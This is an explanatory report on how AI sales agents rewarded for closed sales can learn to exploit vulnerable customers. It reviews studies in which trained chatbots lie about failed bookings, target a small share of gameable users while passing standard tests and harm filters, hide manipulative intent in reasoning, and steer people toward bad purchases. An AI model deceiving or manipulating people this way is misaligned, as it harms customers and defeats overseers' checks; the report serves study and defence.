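# Aligning AI sales agents paid by results with the interests of vulnerable customers

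## How AI sales agents are tuned to close sales, and which customers are vulnerable

An AI sales agent is software that talks with customers, by text or voice, and tries to sell to them. Older automated sellers played recordings or followed fixed menus. An AI sales agent composes each reply during the conversation, and the firm behind it can adjust how it talks until more conversations end in a purchase. Often one firm, the vendor, supplies the model or software, and another, the deployer, sells through it. Some customers are ill, recently bereaved, short of money or losing their memory, and a sale that the deployer counts as a success can cost them savings they cannot replace. Aligning a sales agent with these customers' interests means building and supervising it so that it does not exploit their vulnerability to improve its sales results.

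### The parts of a sales agent

An AI sales agent is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce the next words of a conversation. The deployer writes instructions that set the agent's role, tone and limits. The model on its own has no information about the deployer's products, so the deployer also supplies product data such as prices, features and selling points.

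An AI sales agent learns about customers from their records. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a working system that predicts who will buy and ranks sales leads so that human specialists know whom to contact first. It uses 47 recorded features of each person, including demographics and past behaviour, along with transcripts of sales conversations. Records like these can also contain early signs that a customer is vulnerable, such as asking the same question on every call.

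The channel also matters, because a customer can reread a chat or show it to a relative but must rely on memory after a phone call.

The last part is the power to act. Walmart's shopping assistant, Sparky, can fill a cart from a photo of a handwritten list and choose a brand when the shopper hasn't specified one, according to Rijo (2026), in *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts*. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that it can also reorder regular items automatically. AI may gain similar powers in finance. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), commissioned a review from its executive director Sheldon Mills. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) describes a future in which AI systems recommend actions, start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits.

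An AI sales agent's messages and actions are separate outputs, and an inspector needs to see both. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an AI seller that produces four fields each turn: private reasoning, the choice of buyer, the message, and a command that quotes prices, accepts an offer or quits. In one printed example, the private reasoning contains a plan to quote near the list price to test the buyer's willingness to pay, while the message only proposes two prices.

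### Three routes to a higher conversion rate

The conversion rate is the share of contacts that end in a purchase. A firm can select for closing sales, and so raise this rate, without changing the model. It writes several versions of the model's instructions, assigns customers to them at random, and keeps the version that sells the most.

The second route is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. If the deployer trains the model to imitate past calls that ended in a sale, the model learns the salespeople's bad practices as well as their good ones. For a telemarketing model described in *AI-Salesman* (2025), part of the training score depends on how probable the model makes a reference reply, so whoever chooses the reference replies decides what counts as good selling.

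Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, used imitation only to decide when to give up on a call. They took 11,627 outbound calls from a European telecommunications firm, worked out in hindsight when the salesperson should have quit each one, and fine-tuned a model to reproduce those decisions. The model monitors the call but doesn't speak to the customer. On calls held back for testing, it would have cut total call time by 36% and kept 130 of 132 sales.

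In reinforcement learning, the third route, the model tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Liu and colleagues trained their seller this way against simulated customers played by language models. *SalesLoop* learns from real customers, and its developers retrain it each month with the previous month's conversions as the reward. An agent's selling strategy is whatever it ends up doing with each kind of customer after training by any of these routes, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

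### The sales reward

The score that drives this training is a sales reward if it rises with closed sales or revenue. In its simplest form it is

$$R = \text{commission} \times \mathbf{1}[\text{the sale closes}]$$

where the second term equals 1 if the customer buys and 0 if she does not.

The formula doesn't count whether the customer needed the product or could afford it, what she gave up to pay for it, or what happened a year later, when she may have cancelled or run short of money. If the agent correctly finds that the product is wrong for the customer, the call scores zero, the same as a call it bungled. Because the score never falls below zero, continuing a call with any chance of a sale scores higher on average than hanging up. If the customer has a 5% chance of saying yes, continuing is worth 5% of the commission on average, and hanging up is worth nothing.

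Rewards in actual use are more elaborate, but the additions mostly serve the seller's interests. In the one Manzoor and colleagues describe, the agent's reward is the profit on a completed sale, or zero if it quits first, minus what another call could have earned in the same time. This gives the agent a reason to drop people who seem unlikely to buy, but a confused customer who keeps agreeing does not seem that way.

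Liu and colleagues score a whole round of bargaining over several products:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j \min(P_j - C_j,\; L_j - C_j)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{item } j \text{ sold}]}{\sum_j (L_j - C_j)}$$

Here *P* is the agreed price of an item, *C* is its cost to the seller and *L* is its list price, so the score is the share of the possible profit margin that the seller captured. The score drops to −1 if the seller quotes a price below cost, approaches a buyer who has left, offers something already sold or sends a message in the wrong format. This penalty shows that a hard limit is easy to add to a sales reward, but none of these limits concerns the buyer's welfare.

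That omission matters little in the simulation, where each buyer has a fixed private valuation of each item, drawn from between 40% and 115% of the list price, and nothing the seller says can change it. But on a real call, a good seller changes how much the customer believes a product is worth to her.

### How well the models sell

The most direct measure of selling skill is SalesLLM, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) from April 2026. In *Sell More, Play Less*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models sell financial services and consumer goods in 1,805 scripted scenarios, 1,000 in Chinese and 805 in English. Simulated customers ranged from cooperative to openly hostile. Half the score is the customer's buying intent at the end of the conversation, which a trained classifier rates on five levels, from insult to clear intent to buy. For the other half, a language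 model judges the sales process by whether the customer voiced a commitment and agreed to a definite next step, and whether the agent drew out key facts and resolved objections.

In the Chinese-language test, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, and the two best models (DeepSeek-Chat and GLM-4.6) scored 6.74 out of 10. Human salespeople selling to the same simulated customer scored 6.33, and five of the 15 models beat them. The salespeople had at least a year's experience, but Su and colleagues class them as junior to intermediate, so the comparison doesn't cover experts. The English-language test had no human group.

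The choice of simulated customer affects the ranking a good deal. When Su and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a customer model they had trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.57 in Chinese and 0.24 in English. GPT-4o was easier to persuade and responded politely to pressure, while the trained customer sometimes did not. When one sales model answered a request for time with a limited-time discount and talk of scarcity, the trained customer went from politely deferring to refusing outright.

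Two features of the test matter for vulnerable customers. Agents sometimes invented discounts to win the sale despite explicit instructions to keep to the script, so a written rule did not reliably constrain them even with no money at stake. The score also doesn't measure whether the customer should buy. The test gives each simulated customer motives and problems written to match the product, which leaves little room for customers the product would harm. Agents get credit for asking about budget, time horizon and risk tolerance, as a careful adviser would, but they use the answers to tailor the pitch.

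Newer work suggests that deployers can build a capable sales agent without using the largest models. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that their agent, trained from a model of about 30 billion parameters, matched or beat frontier models with a trillion parameters at capturing profit for the seller. The agent haggled with simulated buyers over substitutable goods, which is very different from selling a pension product to a retired person.

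### What the Sparky figure can support

Evidence from live deployments is thinner, and firms tend to report it in a flattering form. In February 2026, Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, told investors that customers who use its assistant, Sparky, have an average order value about 35% higher than those who do not, according to Modern Retail's *Walmart says AI users build 35% bigger baskets than others* (2026). By November the figure was 40%, according to Best's *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (2026). That headline and Business Standard's *AI has improved basket size by 35%, says Walmart CTO Suresh Kumar* (2026) both present the assistant as the cause of the larger baskets, though Furner's figure only compares users with non-users.

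The comparison cannot show that Sparky makes customers spend more, because customers choose whether to use it. Retail Dive reported that about half of the app's users have tried it. Someone planning a week's meals has more reason to open an assistant than someone buying batteries, and would have placed the bigger order anyway. Order value also differs from total spending. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, wrote that Sparky's users "spent roughly 35% more", but a shopper who combines two $50 orders into one $100 order doubles her order value without spending more.

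A sound test would be to offer the assistant to a random half of customers and compare the total spending of the two halves, including people who were offered it but ignored it. Sparky may well raise sales, but no one can tell from the published figure by how much, or among which customers.

### Who counts as vulnerable

The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The risk therefore depends partly on how the seller behaves. The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum and identifies four drivers that increase a person's risk.

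| Driver | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Conditions that affect day-to-day tasks | Severe illness, hearing loss, cognitive disability |
| Life events | Upheavals in a person's circumstances | Bereavement, job loss, new caring duties |
| Resilience | Low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks | Low savings, heavy debt, erratic income |
| Capability | Low knowledge, confidence or skills | Poor numeracy, weak digital skills, little access to help |

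Age is not on the list of drivers, although retirement is included as a life event and many of the health conditions become more common with age. A healthy 80-year-old with good savings and a clear head may be less exposed than a 35-year-old man who has just lost his job. The drivers also overlap, since a bereavement can cause illness or drain savings. In the FCA's surveys, 46% of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020, and 53% did in October 2020, during the pandemic. Not all of them would come to harm, but a deployer that treats vulnerable customers as rare is mistaken, and one that screens for them by date of birth will miss many.

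### A running case

In an invented case, a 79-year-old widow has undiagnosed memory loss. She holds a $100,000 annuity, a contract in which an insurer takes a sum of money and pays it back later, with interest or as an income. Annuities commonly carry a surrender charge, a fee for taking money out before a set number of years has passed. That period has ended for her annuity, so she can cash it in free of charge, and she may soon need the money for care. A sales agent calls and proposes that she exchange the annuity for a new one. The deployer rewards the agent with an assumed 7% commission if she agrees. Under the formula above, the agent scores $7,000 if she agrees and nothing otherwise.

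The agent could try to get that yes by four kinds of influence, which law and ethics treat very differently.

- Persuasion gives her reasons she can weigh. The agent compares the two interest rates accurately and invites her to think it over.
- Manipulation gets around her judgement, often through a known weakness. The agent notices that she loses the thread when hurried, and presses a deadline that the deployer set for just that purpose.
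- Undue influence is persuasion so excessive that it overcomes her free will and produces an unfair result. The agent rings every day for two weeks and talks her out of consulting her daughter, until she gives in.
- Fraud obtains her agreement by deliberate deceit. The agent tells her that her present insurer is about to collapse, which is false.

The line between persuasion and manipulation is the hardest to draw, and people who study influence disagree about where it lies. The distinction may not matter much for the widow, because persuasion, the mildest of the four, is enough to hurt her. Suppose the agent quotes the new rate correctly, reads out the new surrender charges in full and asks whether she wants to go ahead. She agrees, and by evening she has forgotten the charges. The agent never asked whether she might need the money soon. Everything it said was true, so a filter for false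 claims would pass the call. It is still a mis-sale, because the product was unsuitable for her given facts the seller should have asked about.

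## How training on closed sales leads an agent to exploit a few customers

An agent trained on closed sales can end up selling honestly to nearly everyone and pressing a few customers very hard. Nobody at the deployer has to intend this, because it follows from how the sales reward is calculated.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent talks to 10,000 customers. Pressure, such as false deadlines and repeated calls, annoys 9,800 of them. The other 200 struggle to resist it, perhaps because they are confused, frightened or alone. If the agent sells honestly, 10% of the customers in each group buy. If it uses pressure, 6% of the large group and 60% of the small group buy.

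| Selling strategy | Sales to the 9,800 | Sales to the 200 | All sales | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty with everyone | 980 | 20 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Pressure on everyone | 588 | 120 | 708 | 7.1% |
| Pressure on the 200 only | 980 | 120 | 1,100 | 11% |

A firm that pressed every customer would lose sales and soon stop. An agent earns the highest reward by finding the 200 customers least able to refuse and pressing only them. Sales to those customers rise sixfold, but the agent's overall conversion rate rises by only one percentage point, which a manager could easily attribute to a better script. A reviewer who listened to 50 random calls would have more than one chance in three of hearing no pressure.

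The agent doesn't need to be sure whom it is talking to. If *q* is the probability that a customer belongs to the small group, pressure pays when

$$0.60\,q + 0.06\,(1-q) > 0.10$$

which works out to *q* above about 7.4%. The starting probability is 2%, so a clue that makes it about four times as high is enough, and a repeated question or a mention of a recent funeral might do. Just above that threshold, more than nine in ten of the people the agent presses belong to the group that resents it, and the agent still comes out slightly ahead.

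An agent still has an incentive to exploit vulnerable customers when there are few of them. Suppose a share *v* of customers are vulnerable, and that pressure closes a sale with a fraction *p* of them while honesty closes a sale with a fraction *h*. Pressuring only these customers, rather than being honest with everyone, raises the conversion rate by *v*(*p* − *h*). That gain shrinks with *v* but stays above zero as long as some customers are vulnerable and pressure works better on them than honesty. This calculation doesn't show whether training would find so small a group.

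### The first demonstration

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, were the first to demonstrate that training a chatbot on user feedback can lead it to exploit a few of its users. Their chatbots earned approval, the equivalent of a thumbs-up, and didn't sell anything. But approval and a closed sale both come from the person the model is talking to, so the model can raise its score by changing what that person thinks, honestly or dishonestly.

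They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model of 8 billion parameters from Meta that had already been through safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers took the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and trained the model to produce more of the former and fewer of the latter. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They did it in four settings:

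- In therapy talk, users described a harmful urge, such as gambling or heavy drinking, and gave higher ratings to replies that indulged it. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking assistance, the model tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of it.
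- In action advice, users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, and those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- In political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved well. Booking assistance is the closest of the four to selling, because the customer wants a transaction and has to trust the agent's account of what happened in a system she cannot see.

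### How the model singled out 2% of users

In those first runs, every simulated user was what Williams and colleagues call gameable, meaning that harmful tactics could win the user's approval. This is least realistic for therapy talk, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so in that setting they made only some users gameable, as few as 2%. The model still learned to encourage harmful urges in the gameable users, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. They ran this test only in therapy talk, so the evidence that a model can target so small a group comes from one of the four settings.

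The model could tell users apart because each came with a short profile. The profiles of gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles implied that users made their own decisions. These hints were very obvious, so the researchers ran further tests with weaker hints or none, in which half the users were gameable.

With no profile, the model learned even faster than before if the user's opening message made the user's type fairly clear. If the opening messages were hard to tell apart, the model struggled when it had only one reply but had no trouble with two. In another version, the opening messages were identical and only the user's later responses could reveal the type. The model then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with everyone else. An agent that is unsure which type of user it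 is talking to therefore harms other users too, as one would expect from the 7.4% threshold.

In the last version, which matters most for a deployer, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned this colour code faster than it had learned from descriptions of gullible people. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. Deleting age and health from the customer record therefore gives little protection, because any field that correlates with vulnerability can serve as the signal, and a system like *SalesLoop* records dozens.

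### Why standard evaluations missed it

The researchers then gave the trained models two published tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Even the models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from it. Standard tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a model that targets gameable users more precisely gets better scores.

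The behaviour carried over to topics that were not in the training examples, and a model trained on action advice also lied about failed bookings.

Reading the model's private reasoning didn't help much either. Williams and colleagues took a model trained with users of whom 10% were gameable and asked it to reason privately before it replied. The reasoning almost never led it to drop the harmful advice. The model usually justified the advice as good for the user, sometimes while openly planning to steer him, and rarely stated a harmful motive without such a justification. An inspector who searches a sales agent's reasoning for bad intentions may therefore miss harmful advice that the agent justifies as good for the customer.

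### How safety training and filtering backfired

The researchers tried two remedies that a careful deployer might also try. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the published tests, so a deployer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

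The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and filter out the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried asking it a general question about harm, giving it a written list of principles, having it rate harm on a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and keeping the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every case.

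In booking assistance, the filter made the problem harder to see. The model learned to discourage people from booking at all, with remarks like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?", rather than to claim false bookings. The filter let these remarks through, even though it had been instructed that the user could not see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

The filter failed in a different way on therapy talk and political questions. It caught most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. A filter on a sales agent has the same weakness, since calls like the one to the widow with memory loss would pass it and be rewarded.

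Judge models newer than GPT-4o-mini are also unreliable at detecting exploitation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on customer-service assistants that had a hidden sales goal. The judges had to recognize replies that used a customer's distress, money trouble, ignorance or isolation as a reason to take the company's preferred option. Judge models without special training, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged at most 62% on sets where guessing would score 50%. Smaller models fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 79%, but they did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training. Filters are worth having, but at these error rates they would let a good deal of exploitation into the training data.

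### Sales pitches trained on simulated shoppers

The best-known experiment that tests selling directly is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou had two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write one-paragraph pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. They used 1,024 product descriptions for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini played 20 shoppers, each with a short biography, who read two pitches for the same product and chose one.

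The researchers trained each model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the pitch that most shoppers preferred and discards the other. Text feedback also trains it to predict what each shopper thought of the two pitches. The researchers always instructed the models to write a pitch "while staying true to the provided description". GPT-4o then judged whether each pitch was likely to count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law.

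| Model and training method | How often shoppers preferred the trained model's pitch | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 40% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 6% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14% |

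People usually cite El and Zou's study for its finding that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. El and Zou kept both figures in the abstract when the paper appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but the figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% is a margin in a contest between two pitches, where 50% is a tie, and does not mean that shoppers bought more. The 14.0% is a rise from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27.

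Even that small rise is uncertain. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times, and in two of the three runs the Llama model's rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The rise in the Qwen model under rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 pitches to 15, looks more solid, because every run after training was higher than every run before. Yet that model hardly sold any better despite the extra misrepresentation.

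El and Zou repeated the experiment with shoppers described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The Llama model's misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58% under text feedback, with no overlap between the runs. The Qwen model's sales improved more than in the first experiment, but its misrepresentation hardly changed. The results suggest that training on sales can make a model less truthful even when it is instructed to be truthful, but the effect is small and doesn't closely track sales performance.

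The study provides no evidence about targeting. The model wrote a single pitch for all 20 shoppers and had no information about any of them, so it could not treat them differently.

### Agents trained on bargaining profit

The effects are larger in bargaining experiments, where the agent has someone to respond to. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum. In each round, both named a price and sent a message, and if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The trained agent's reward was its share of the gap between the private maximum and minimum, and did not depend on whether it was honest.

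Training the seller raised the average price by 35% or 47% of that gap, depending on the training method. Its honesty, which GPT-5.2 scored from 0 to 4, fell by as much as 0.72 points. With the method that produced the 47% rise, the average price exceeded the buyer's maximum, so the typical buyer lost money by trading. Under the midpoint rule, this can happen only if the buyer offers more than its maximum, despite having access to that figure. The buyer was an untrained copy of the same small model, and the seller had evidently learned to elicit offers from it that no sensible buyer would make.

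The seller applied most of its pressure through prices, but its messages mattered too. Removing the messages and leaving only the prices cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 63% to 2.5% in one condition. The higher prices and the loss of honesty also appeared with more expensive goods, and a second judge model's ratings also showed the loss of honesty.

The seller built by Liu and colleagues shows how an agent might learn to tell its customers apart. It had too few messages to haggle at length with every buyer. As its profit rose in training, it got better at working out from the conversation which buyer valued which product most and at directing its offers accordingly, though it was not directly rewarded for this. The skill carried over to new kinds of market.

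In that simulation the skill may even help buyers, since it steers products to the people who value them. On a real call, a customer may seem willing to pay a high price because she has misunderstood the product, and a profit reward does not distinguish her from someone who wants it more. Liu and colleagues report tests of profit, matching and obedience to the rules of the market, but not of honesty.

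Selecting instructions by their results can also favour emotional tactics. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) added instructions such as "You feel angry" to a negotiating agent's prompt. They tried many sequences drawn from seven emotions, kept those that won the best prices in the fewest rounds, and recombined them to make new ones. The resulting agents beat agents with no emotional instructions and agents with a fixed emotion. The improved agents were buyers negotiating with other language models, so this is not evidence about harm to customers. But a deployer who compares scripts by their sales is using the same kind of selection.

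### An experiment in which lying did not rise

Not every experiment finds that commercial training makes a model more dishonest. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, a test of customer-service agents whose company prefers not to give customers what they are owed. For example, a customer is entitled to a refund to her card, but the company prefers to give store credit. The test first checks that the model knows what the customer is owed, so that a false denial counts as a lie and not a mistake.

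Under this pressure, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 51% of conversations before any extra training. Three methods of training it toward the company's preferred outcome produced rates of 50% to 53%, no clear change. Training it to imitate conversations in which customers got what they were owed lowered the rate to 40%.

This is real counter-evidence, but the training was light. The model had reached the company's preferred outcome in only 10% of the conversations that supplied the training examples, so it had few successes to imitate. The reinforcement-learning version was trained for only 50 steps. The paper warns that heavier training might give a different result. A model that already lies half the time also has less room to become more dishonest than one that starts out honest.

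Another result from the same benchmark is relevant to the 98-and-2 example. The simulated customers began with low, medium or high trust in the agent. The 11 models that lied most did so about 38% of the time whatever the customer's trust, so they were not singling out trusting people. But their lies succeeded about 18% of the time with distrustful customers and 58% of the time with trusting ones, or about three times as often. The researchers had designed the customers to behave this way, so the exact numbers mean little. But if real customers differ in the same direction, an agent rewarded for successful outcomes would get more reward, on average, for lying to trusting people. The model in therapy talk learned to target people from this kind of difference.

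### From simulated buyers to real sales

None of these experiments trained a sales agent on real customers and then checked how it treated the vulnerable ones. Several differences between therapy talk and selling affect whether the therapy-talk result carries over, some making it more likely and others less.

Rewarding an agent for sales differs from rewarding it for user approval. Buying costs money and approving doesn't, so real customers should be harder to win over by unfair means. But approval at least requires the user to feel satisfied. A customer who feels cornered may give a bad rating and still sign the contract, and an agent rewarded only for sales would get the same reward as if the customer were happy.

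The researchers also simulated the customers and designed some of them to be gameable, so the 2% result shows what training does if such people exist, not how many there are. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument depends only on there being a small minority. That is easy to accept for sales, since human salespeople have always found some customers they could push into a bad purchase. El and Zou raise a stronger objection, that real people know things from outside the conversation and can punish a seller who invents facts. This should restrain an agent with most customers, but it offers less protection to those who don't check what they were told or don't remember it.

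Williams and colleagues found the same harmful shift in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, which weakens the objection that the result applies only to small models. However, they tested the 2% case only on the smaller Llama model. Newer models may be less prone to exploiting customers before this training begins. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, 14 of 15 models followed a hidden sales goal just because an instruction set it, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to push it. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception and pushed the goal in about 2% of replies at most. If a model almost never exploits people, reinforcement learning has much less exploitative behavior to reward. These studies did not test whether such restraint survives months of training on conversions.

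A low average rate of deception is not very reassuring, because an agent that misleads only the 2% of customers who are easiest to mislead still has clean conversations with the other 98%. An honest agent would also have a low rate, so a low rate can't show whether an agent is targeting a few customers.

Williams and colleagues expect stronger training to make the problem worse. They argue that the cause is the flawed feedback rather than the particular method, so a method that is better at raising the score will also be better at finding the flaws. Later results partly support this. Reinforcement learning on bargaining profit had a large effect, but the short run on KnownLieBench had none. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, about the length of a real sales chat. Harm did not increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two turns, because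 the training became unstable. They attribute this to their weak method and expect better ones to succeed, which is plausible but was untested at the time of their experiments.

The best evidence against a pessimistic reading is a randomized trial on 100 live websites, reported in *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026). It tested Javo, a sales agent made by Tannenbaum's company. Javo's developers trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations, partly by teaching it to prefer replies that had come before a step toward a purchase. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no agent. Human auditors found false scarcity, false urgency or invented social proof in only 0.01% of its turns. A typical conversation had eight messages, perhaps four of them from Javo. If Javo had used one such trick on 2% of its customers, the auditors should have found tricks in about 0.5% of its turns,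 fifty times the actual rate.

So this agent was probably not using those tricks on a hidden minority. But it also had an output filter and explicit instructions against such tactics, and the audit did not cover true statements that exploit someone's confusion or distress. Tannenbaum planned to compare results by industry, device, language and price level, among other things, but not by customers' vulnerability. On the three financial advisory sites, where a bad sale could have cost people most, the agent only booked consultations and recommended no products.

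Tannenbaum also tested a version of Javo trained without the 34,000 examples that taught it limits, such as offering only discounts the store had approved. This version scored slightly higher than the full one on SalesLLM, the sales benchmark by Su and colleagues (7.13 against 7.01). But on a separate test of handling retail tasks within a store's rules, it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the full version and 65% for the model before any sales training. Training on sales alone had made the model worse at following rules, and adding the examples about limits more than reversed this with almost no loss of selling skill.

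## How far AI sellers move real buyers, and how they treat weaker ones

The training experiments used language models as customers, so they can't show how much a sales agent would influence a real person. Several recent experiments with people give some idea. In other studies, researchers told commercial models to serve a company's interests and recorded how they treated customers who were poor or in trouble. All of these studies got their results with a few lines of instructions, without training a model to sell.

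### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 American eBook readers each chose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles. The researchers publicly registered their predictions beforehand. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books each participant saw as "sponsored", and in most versions participants weren't told. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

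| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

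The detection score measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page hardly influenced people's choices. Replacing it with a chatbot made no significant difference either. The large effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

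The chatbots steered participants toward sponsored books partly by making the other books sound less appealing. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached caveats to the alternatives or described them without enthusiasm. Provably false praise was rare, so an inspector should check for false claims and also review how an agent describes the options it isn't trying to sell.

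After choosing, participants could keep the book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. But they had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the rest, and readers lost little by being steered to them. The researchers had also predicted that the chatbots would raise the share who kept their book, and they did not. So the experiment shows that a model can redirect people who are going to choose something anyway. Tannenbaum's live trial of Javo is better evidence that an agent can produce extra sales.

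### Why the labels did so little

The labelled version is the closest match to most sales agents, since customers who get a sales call usually know the caller wants to sell them something. Participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, then saw "Sponsored" beside each of those books. The share who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels may help somewhat. Even a 15-point fall would leave the chatbot about twice as effective as the search page.

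Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels told people which books had sponsors but did not make them see the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. In support of this, about 5% of participants in each persuasion version gave up a book they had meant to keep once the researchers explained the whole experiment, and those who had seen labels all along were just as likely to do so. A deployer should still disclose that its agent is selling, but it can't rely on disclosure to protect customers.

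### Steering people toward bad purchases

The sponsored books were no worse than the others, but Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether a chatbot could move people to worse options. Of their 233 participants, 116 considered three imaginary purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. For each purchase, one of the four options fitted the stated needs and budget, one looked like a scam, one was over budget, and one was cheap at first but carried recurring fees.

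Participants rated the options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the chatbot tried to help. A second had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points for moving the person to a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and nothing for the good one. These points resemble a sales reward, but they appeared only in the instructions and were not used in training. A third version had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

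The participant's favourite shifted to a bad option in 61.4% and 59.6% of purchases with the two manipulative chatbots, compared with 28.3% with the helpful one. Some of these people had started from a different bad option. The helpful chatbot moved people toward the good option in 31.7% of purchases, and the manipulative ones did so in about 5%. Adding the list of tactics did not increase the harmful shifts, so a deployer can't make an agent safe just by leaving such tactics out of its script. Most participants still called the manipulative chatbots helpful.

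The participants, whose average age was about 31, rated imaginary products and had nothing at stake. Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that made people easier to influence. Lower self-esteem was associated with worse purchases, but they tested more than 20 traits and circumstances, so the association may be due to chance.

### Real money, in small amounts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to the charity Save the Children after a text chat of about ten minutes. Some participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

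The researchers' related experiments on political opinions suggest why. The AI wrote about 300 words per reply almost instantly, while champion debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Listeners' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

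That last finding weakens El and Zou's objection that real people can punish a seller who invents facts. Most of these participants couldn't tell during the conversation, and a customer who finds out later may already have signed.

About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they donated. This fading matters less in a sale, because the effect only has to last until the customer agrees. However, the sums were tiny, and people may part with a bonus more easily than with savings. The canvassers also could only use text, and the researchers note that experienced salespeople might have done better.

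### Whose interest the models put first

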